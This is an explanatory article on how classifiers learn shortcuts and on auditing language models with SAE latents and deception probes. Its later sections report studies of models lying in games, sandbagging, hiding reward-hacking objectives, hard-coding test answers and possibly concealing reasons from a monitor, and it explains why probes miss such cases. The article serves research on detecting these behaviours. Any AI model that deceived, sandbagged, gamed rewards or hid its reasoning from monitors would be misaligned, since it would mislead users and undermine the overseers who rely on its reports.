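Within either hospital, the classifier's AUC is exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, because it gives every X-ray from the same hospital the same score. It seems to detect pneumonia only because its AUC across both hospitals is above 0.5. Testing on more X-rays from these hospitals would not reveal the problem unless someone calculated the AUC for each hospital separately.

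That is easy once someone suspects the hospital. When nobody knows what the cue might be, researchers need a way to search for it.

### Clustering the explanations

One approach is to look at which parts of each image a classifier relied on, and then group the images by this. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, called their version spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It starts from a method that divides the classifier's output among the pixels. Working backwards from the output, each neuron passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

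$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the contribution of input *i* to neuron *j*, and *R* is relevance. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and received 3 units from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 6 and 2. At the end, every pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the output. SpRAy then has four steps:

1. Compute a heat map of these scores for every image of a class.
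2. Shrink the heat maps to a common size.
3. Cluster them, so that images with relevance in similar places end up together.
4. Look for clusters that are clearly separate from the rest, and show them to a person.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this method to PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. They found four clusters for the class "horse". The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on a copyright tag in the other two. The tag was in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. It formed two clusters because its position in the frame differed between portrait and landscape pictures.

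The classifier that used the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier that summarises the statistics of small image patches and is not a neural network. A neural network trained on the same classes relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its output. The two models were almost equally good at finding horses in the test set, with average precision of 80% and 82%, so nobody could tell from the benchmark scores alone which one used the tag.

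However, the network also used a shortcut. It required square images, so the researchers had padded other images by repeating the pixels at the border, which mostly added plain blue to pictures of aeroplanes. SpRAy found a cluster of aeroplane pictures where the network relied on this padding, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

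SpRAy is well suited to cues that occupy their own part of the image, because a heat map shows where the relevant pixels are but not which of their attributes matter. If a classifier recognised horses by their brown colour, the heat maps would highlight the horse, so nothing would look wrong. A cue that affects the whole image, such as the contrast of a particular X-ray machine, might be equally hard to notice.

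### Searching for groups of errors

Slice discovery is a way to look for shortcuts by examining the mistakes they cause, without having to guess the cue beforehand. An algorithm groups similar images on which the model often fails into clusters, called slices. A person then looks at each slice and describes what its images have in common, such as "stop signs in snow".

The description might still be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this on a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. They used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and a baseline that simply picked misclassified images at random. Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw 12 slices and described where they thought the model was failing. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description and calculated

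$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on all images of the object} - \text{accuracy on images that fit the description}$$

They counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They had enough matching images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the slices | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
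| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors in the last column was statistically significant. Within the slices from the two algorithms, coherence did not predict correctness. The correlation between the number of images that fitted a description and whether it was correct was 0.06. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from these slices.

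Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms cause this by selecting errors. Suppose a model detects 70% of all trains and 70 of the 100 trains in snow. An algorithm can fill a slice with 20 of the 30 snowy trains that the model missed. Every image in the slice fits the description "trains in snow" and the model is wrong about all of them, but the gap between its detection rates for trains in snow and for all trains is zero.

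The three participants who looked at each slice also often disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of slices, and each gave a different one for 30%. With 15 participants and one model, the study can't rule out a modest link between coherence and correctness. The random errors were consistent with such a link, since they were both the least coherent and the least often described correctly. The study does show that a description needs to be tested on new images.

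A slice can also mix a cue with the intended category. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) trained a classifier to represent each class in Waterbirds by several prototypes. The pictures closest to one prototype showed grebes, auklets, guillemots and terns, often against bamboo or other land backgrounds. The paper calls this cluster "visually-coherent but ecologically-confounded". A person could describe these pictures by the birds' compact bodies or by the bamboo, but the pictures alone don't show which of these placed them near the prototype.

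Slice discovery can also miss accidental cues, because it looks for clusters of errors. If a bird feeder appears only in pictures of hummingbirds, a classifier that mistakes feeders for hummingbirds makes no errors on the data by doing so, and slice discovery has no cluster to find.

### Annotating a network's components

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for coherent but accidental cues inside a ResNet50 that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The network was trained to resist adversarial attacks, which helps because changing an image to excite part of such a network produces recognisable objects instead of noise.

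A class's score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer before the output. For each training picture of, say, a hummingbird, the researchers listed how much every neuron added to the "hummingbird" score, and applied principal component analysis to these lists. This lets them write the score for class *k* as

$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

where each *α* is the contribution of one component. A strong component often marks a subgroup of the training pictures, much as it did for the artificial union of cats and cars. One component for "hummingbird" marked pictures with a red feeder, which was visible in about 15% of the training pictures.

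A person inspected ten components per class, looking at the five training pictures with the highest contributions, heat maps, and an image generated from plain grey to maximise the component. They marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class, the five pictures consistently showed that same thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted it. Inspecting all of ImageNet this way took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 classes. They included a component for graffiti in the class "freight car" and one for eucalyptus leaves in "koala".

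An earlier project, Salient ImageNet, had five people label individual neurons instead. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, it found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it used a weaker criterion, mainly whether the heat maps lay outside the object. It missed the bird feeder because the most important neurons for "hummingbird" all responded to similar pictures.

Neuhaus and colleagues then tested whether the cues worked without the object. They collected 75 photographs of each of 100 cues with the object absent, and used AUC to measure how well classifiers separated these from real pictures of the class. An AUC of 1 means that every picture of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" score than every picture of a feeder without one. They also tried a repair, SpuFix, which removes a spurious component's contribution to the class score whenever that contribution is positive. SpuFix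 needs no retraining, and they found a way to transfer it to other networks.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | AUC | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-resistant ResNet50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B, first trained on a larger version | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G, one of the most accurate tested | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

SpuFix lowered the ResNet50's accuracy by 0.6 points and barely lowered that of the other networks. It helped the ResNet50 most, probably because the components came from that network and match other networks only approximately.

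The larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus. Training on it rewards a network for distinguishing a feeder from a hummingbird, which may explain part of the improvement. But flags and shop fronts still strongly affected the classes "flagpole" and "bookshop".

These scores are a poor guide to how often the errors occur in everyday use, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers, including the ResNet50, had assigned to the wrong class. The method can also miss cues, since a person sees only ten components per class and may not recognise a subtle one.

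### Changing the cue or removing the latent

Clusters and annotations suggest a cue, and an intervention tests whether it affects the output. The simplest way is to add the cue to an image or remove it while leaving everything else alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both with the copyright tag, and the Fisher vector model gave these answers:

| Picture | With the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
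| Horse | Horse | Not a horse |
| Sports car on grass | Horse | Not a horse |

In these pictures, the model's answer depended on the tag, not the animal. Correlations in the original collection could not have shown this so clearly, because it contained no tagged sports cars.

It is harder to change an attribute such as a spotted breast without changing anything else. Klotz and colleagues tried to do this with edited pairs of bird pictures, which they used to test the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Any such test depends on the quality of the edit. If the editing tool leaves a blurred patch where the spots were, a latent may respond to the blur.

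For language models, researchers can remove the cue from the activations instead. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced a procedure for this in 2024, called SHIFT, and Karvonen and colleagues turned it into a test for SAEs. Suppose that in a set of short biographies, all the nurses are women and all the professors are men. A linear probe trained to predict profession can use either attribute. The test has three steps:

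1. Find a small number of latents that carry information about gender and affect the probe.
2. Set those latents to zero and rebuild the activations without them.
3. Measure how accurately the probe predicts profession when it no longer goes with gender.

If accuracy rises, the probe was relying on gender, and the latents isolated at least part of that information. Karvonen and colleagues removed between 5 and 500 latents, focusing on 20 because a person could reasonably inspect that many. In their 2025 comparison of seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on this test.

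Failure is harder to interpret, because setting latents to zero removes a concept completely only if someone has found all the latents that represent it. An SAE may have separate latents for "she", for women's names and for words like "mother", and the probe can use any that remain. Lovering and Pavlick had the same problem when they erased layout from an image model. Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler methods did better than SAEs on several tasks in their benchmark, so those methods are worth trying before relying on an SAE to remove a cue.

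### Accidental for what purpose?

SHIFT requires someone to decide that profession is the target and gender is the shortcut. A researcher who wanted to predict gender from the same biographies and activations could remove the latents for profession instead. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes Clever Hans behaviour as the use of "unintended cues", so the concept depends on someone's intentions. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that connecting horses with copyright tags is perfectly valid within their dataset. One could therefore object that "accidental" describes the user's wishes rather than a mistake by the model.

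Statistics can partly answer this objection when the data contain exceptions. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures have the "wrong" background, and these show that the label depends on the bird. Someone still has to treat the exceptions as informative and not as labelling mistakes, which do occur. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* also reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. The biographies contain no exceptions, so the data fit both categories equally well, as with "green" and "grue".

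The pneumonia example shows that the same cue can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. The hospital is good evidence of how likely a patient is to have pneumonia, since the rate is 30% at one hospital and 2% at the other. But a score that reflects the hospital is useless to a doctor who wants a second opinion on the X-ray itself. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people also use context, and say that a spurious feature is difficult to define properly. They call a cue "harmful" only if it can make a classifier predict a class by itself when the object is absent. By that standard, a classifier may use hurdles as extra evidence for a horse as long as it doesn't predict a horse from hurdles alone.

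However, much of what makes a shortcut a problem doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. The user's purpose doesn't affect whether adding a tag changes the classifier's answer, or whether tags accompany horses in other photo collections. It determines only which of these facts matter.

Stating the purpose as a training objective may not be enough. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play a pinball video game for points. It ignored the flippers and nudged the table so that the ball kept passing over a scoring switch. This strategy served the stated objective very well, though on a real machine it would probably have triggered the tilt mechanism and ended the game. A more useful statement of purpose would also specify which changes should not affect the answer. A network that labels a photo "horse" should still do so after a tag is removed, and a network's reading of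 an X-ray should not depend on the hospital. Researchers can test requirements like these directly once they have thought of them.

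## What this means for auditing a model

Testing whether a copyright tag changes a classifier's answer is simple compared with testing whether a model deceives its users, because an honest answer and a deceptive one can look identical. Auditors who search language models for hidden or unwanted behaviour therefore sometimes examine activations as well as answers. Suppose an auditor finds a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent labelled "deception" and checks whether it fires on a set of transcripts. Getting from there to a verdict takes four steps:

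1. The label is right, so the inputs that activate the latent have deception in common.
2. The latent is active on these transcripts, or silent.
3. The model therefore represents deception while producing them, or doesn't.
4. The model is therefore deceiving someone, or isn't.

The auditor observes only whether the latent fires. The rest depends on what kind of category the latent has.

| If the category is | An active latent may mean | A silent latent may mean |
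|---|---|---|
| Gerrymandered | The transcript belongs to an unrelated part of the category | The deception falls into a gap in the category |
| A shortcut | The cue is present without any deception | The deception lacks the usual cue |
| A method artefact | The text contains a pattern that the network never had to learn | The network represents deception, but the SAE has no single latent for it |

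Even when an auditor has correctly labelled a category as deception, finding it active doesn't show that the model is deceiving anyone. A model also has to represent deception to summarise a novel about a swindler or check an email for fraud.

### Why silence is weaker evidence

When a latent fires, the auditor can read the passage and judge whether the label fits. If it doesn't fire, there is no passage to inspect, so the auditor can't tell whether the model is honest or the latent has gaps, like the latent for "starts with S" that doesn't fire on "short".

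Suppose a latent fires on 20% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. The odds of deception are then multiplied by 20 if it fires, and by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, if it doesn't. An auditor who starts with a 10% probability of deception would raise it to 69% if the latent fired, but lower it only to 8% if it didn't. Not firing would be strong evidence of honesty if the latent fired on nearly all deceptive transcripts, but explanation scores don't measure what fraction it fires on.

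DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, give an example of silent latents. They adapted a party game in which one player has a secret role and can win by lying about it. Given an invented record of earlier rounds, all 38 models lied about their role at least once. In public SAEs for Gemma, latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of these lies. Only one related latent, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related latents up or down didn't stop the lies, although turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

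These results are preliminary, and some models played only two games. The labels may be wrong, or other latents may carry the information. The latents may also be correctly inactive, if the model treats a lie that the game requires as a move in the game.

### False alarms when deception is rare

Firing is also weak evidence if most of the alarms come from something harmless. Imagine a detector that fires on 90% of deceptive transcripts and 90% of fictional dialogue, and on nothing else. Out of every thousand transcripts, 1 is deceptive and 50 are fictional. The share of alarms that are right is

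$$\frac{1 \times 0.9}{1 \times 0.9 + 50 \times 0.9} = \frac{1}{51} \approx 2\%$$

Catching every deceptive transcript wouldn't help if the detector also flagged all the fiction, because the equal rates cancel out. Cutting the rate at which it flags fiction from 90% to 9% would raise the share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive to 17%. An ordinary test could miss the problem. On 500 deceptive transcripts, 500 honest ones and no fiction, the detector would be right 95% of the time and raise no false alarms.

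Real probes have a similar weakness. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two published probes for Llama 3.3 70B on transcripts that contained falsehoods but no attempt to mislead. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the transcripts in which the model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only" or recited an actor's line. They did better when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, flagging fewer than 36% of those transcripts. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with false beliefs, one probe flagged 96% and the other 4%. Gupta and colleagues caution that other probes may behave differently.

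A stricter threshold can make a probe's alarms less reliable. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on records of AI agents at work. The probe's AUC was 0.979, so it nearly always ranked a falsified record above an honest one. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsified records, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If these rates held for whole transcripts and one in a thousand were deceptive, 2.8% of alarms would be correct at the looser threshold and 1.9% at the stricter one, because the stricter threshold would halve the false alarms but lose two-thirds of the correct ones.

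A detector can be useful even if only about 2% of the transcripts it flags are deceptive. In the auditor's full set, the rate was 0.1%, so a flagged transcript is about twenty times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random. That is a good reason to read the flagged transcripts, but it isn't enough evidence to report that the model deceives people.

### Whether deception probes carry over to new settings

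These calculations also assume the detector works as well in the audit as it did in testing. If the model deceives in a way the test didn't include, the detection rate may be much lower.

A probe can transfer well between topics and still have learned a spurious feature. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. At some layers, the AUC was a perfect 1.0. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

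Other tests vary the kind of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when nothing pressures it to lie. In the hardest set, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.12 on this set, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

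Al Zami and colleagues tested a direction built without examples of the benchmark's lies. They had the model play honest and deceptive characters, then took the difference between the average activations for the two. Adding characters who deny what they know improved the results on the hardest set, but this was because the direction picked up the wording of a denial. Of Llama's 139 lies in this set, 125 were claims not to know something. Checking whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations.

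To remove this shortcut, they compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." At Llama's middle layer, none of the directions based on characters separated the lies from the honest answers better than random directions typically do. Al Zami and colleagues had built another direction that did separate them, by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could and following both with the same scripted denials. It worked on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the last.

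Different kinds of deception may need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Gemma 2 9B using pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best match for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

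Choosing among many probes after seeing the results inflates the last figure somewhat, but tests on synthetic data suggested that matched probes often do better even when chosen in advance. Probes trained directly on a dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain the information, but a probe trained on one kind of deception often reads the wrong direction for another.

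*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and events in fiction, worked well on the others. Their AUC fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer for the user's, and was about as low when the instructions told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each one.

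Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general direction for truth alongside narrower ones. But the combined probe would be expected to succeed even if the union were arbitrary, since a linear probe with thousands of dimensions can often separate "A or B or C" from everything else. In their steering experiments, the narrower directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while the general one made it slightly worse. This suggests that the model may not use the general direction to produce its answers.

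Leaving out one kind of lie during training is a better test for a general category. When Al Zami and colleagues did this with Liars' Bench, the average AUC on the omitted sets was about 0.92, excluding the lies about knowledge. Several kinds of lie therefore seem to share something that a probe can find.

More flexible probes might find what simple ones miss. *Telling FIBS* (2026) argues that earlier work relied on simple probes and narrow data, and reports highly effective probes in a setting where earlier ones had failed to detect a model's hidden goal. But flexible probes also memorise more easily, so control tasks matter even more for them.

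### Uncertain examples of deception

All these scores depend on someone having labelled the test transcripts correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways in which an apparent example can mislead:

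- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have no aim concerning what Alice believes.
- The model may be playing a part, as in the party game.
- The prompt may have changed what the model treats as true, in which case its false statement is sincere.

A model trained to assess loan applications was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically in its summaries. It could have been hiding its reason from the monitor, or it could simply have learned to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. These explanations are hard to tell apart, so Smith and colleagues recommend changing the evidence the model has about its audience and observing whether its behaviour changes.

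Auditing a model for deception depends partly on whether "deception" is itself a coherent category. A stick insect, an opossum playing dead and a bluffing poker player all mislead others. We group them by that effect, so there is little reason to expect a single internal mechanism behind all of them. A detector that responds only to bluffs might detect strategic deception very well and still score badly on a test with many reflexive cases, such as the opossum's.

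An auditor can look for lies instead of deceptive intent, as Liars' Bench does. Smith and colleagues think this helps, but the auditor still has to establish what the model believes. Test sets can also contain simpler mistakes. Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of the 150 scenarios in a benchmark called DeceptionBench had at least one version that left out the fact the model was supposed to be hiding.

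Claims that a model recognised a test raise the same difficulties, and Gupta and colleagues say they are hypotheses that need independent evidence. A probe trained to separate test prompts from ordinary requests might respond to tidy formatting, invented company names or unusually high stakes. To check this, an auditor could rewrite real requests in the style of a test and test prompts in the style of real requests. If the probe's output changed with the style, "evaluation awareness" would be the wrong name for what it detects. If it didn't, the auditor could change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model behaved differently.

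### Searching for hidden behaviours

An auditor can also start without a named category. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that searched the model discovered the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat the search once they know the answer.

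Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of discouraging confessions, which made 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set.

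With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best addition was a tool that had another model write varied openings for the audited model to continue, which raised success to 58.0% without access to activations. SAEs helped little overall, but in one set of runs the agent found a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation once in 16 attempts without them and 8 times with them. It had asked about policy because of latents for AI governance and criticism of government. With each of three other tools, it found the same behaviour 14 or 15 times.

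Showing the agent a relevant latent was not always enough. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed latents for the format of such problems, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Steering along a direction labelled "honesty" reduced success to 22.3%, partly because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

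These figures may underestimate what SAEs can contribute. The SAE tool used only 50 general prompts, so it was unlikely to show latents for behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. It also discarded positions in the text where the active latents had no common theme, and a behaviour that nobody has a name for might produce that pattern. But the researchers had trained each behaviour in deliberately, which may make it easier to find than one that develops by itself. The figures also don't measure false accusations, since a run with nine wrong guesses could still count as a success.

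Human auditors faced a related problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests. One model scored significantly higher on a deception probe when it was underperforming. In two others, the probes also fired on harmless habits, such as using double negatives or repeating the options of a multiple-choice question. The auditors recognised these false alarms but had no clean way to correct for them. An auditor can therefore know that a probe uses a shortcut and still be unable to recover the signal it was meant to measure.

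### Discovering concepts and acting on them

In *Position*, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are often worse than simpler methods for detecting a concept the user already has in mind, such as "deception", or steering a model with it, but especially good for finding out which concepts matter. They use this difference to explain the mixed record of SAEs.

The evidence against SAEs comes from tasks with known concepts. Peng and colleagues cite a study of 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the original activations. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activations it came from. In another study, prompting and further training both worked better than SAEs for making a model discuss a chosen concept.

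Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have done well in cases where researchers did not start with a concept to look for. Researchers have used SAEs to find which properties of headlines predict how many people read them. They also found a latent for "rabbit" that was active in a language model at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, well before the model wrote the word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments that changed the activations supported the idea.

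An unreliable latent does less damage in discovery than in detection, because in discovery the user can check the concept without it. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, someone can label the headlines directly and test the claim, even if the latent missed some protests. Detection relies on the latent itself to find cases, so any gap in its coverage means missed cases.

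This is a good reason not to treat the "deception" latent as an alarm, but it is only a limited defence of using SAEs in auditing. The check works only if people can see the concept in the text. They can see whether a headline mentions a protest, but nothing in the sentence "I do not know the answer" shows whether it is a lie. To check whether a latent detects such lies, an auditor needs a separate record of what the model knows.

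*AuditBench* also tests discovery, since the agent doesn't know the behaviour in advance, and SAEs helped little there on average. Peng and colleagues could reasonably blame the agent for the failure in the programming case, because it had the right latent in front of it. But that doesn't explain why other tools helped the same agent more.

Peng and colleagues consider two further objections. Some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, so success at discovery would matter less. This objection applies to an auditor who must decide whether a particular model is safe to release. Others think the distinction is too sharp, because newer SAE methods have done well at steering, and Peng and colleagues don't rule this out. A list of discovered concepts also can't show that a model is safe, because SAEs leave out many coherent categories.

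### What to report for each category

Gupta and colleagues separate three kinds of claim. A behavioural claim describes what a model does, a functional claim describes what effects this has, and a causal claim explains why it happens. "The probe fired on 40 transcripts" doesn't support a causal claim such as "the model intended to deceive". They accept that early evidence can justify monitoring or further investigation when the possible harm is serious, as long as the report describes the evidence accurately. For every category it names, an audit report should therefore state:

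- **The definition and its near misses.** Reflexes, role-play and sincere errors can all look like deception, so the report should say which of them count.
- **False alarms on harmless lookalikes.** Two published probes flagged at least 87% of sarcastic answers.
- **The detection rate on new cases.** Even well-described latents can miss many passages like the ones they fire on. Without this rate, the report can't say what silence means.
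- **Results on kinds of deception absent from training.** A probe that works on some lies can rank others backwards, as the AUC of 0.12 shows.
- **Results with the wording held fixed.** Checking for a denial of knowledge was enough to identify most lies in one dataset.
- **The score of a suitable baseline.** Partly random SAEs can score almost as well as fully trained ones.
- **Whether the unit reappears.** More than half of an SAE's latents can change with the random seed.
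- **How many units the auditor searched.** Some latents will match any label by chance if the search is large enough.
- **The effect of changing the unit.** Steering with the "toxic persona" latent changed GPT-4o's behaviour, whereas adjusting latents labelled "deception" didn't stop Llama from lying.
- **The expected share of correct alarms.** This requires an estimate of how common both deception and its lookalikes are where people will use the model. In the example with fictional dialogue, a detector that caught 90% of deception was right in only 2% of its alarms.
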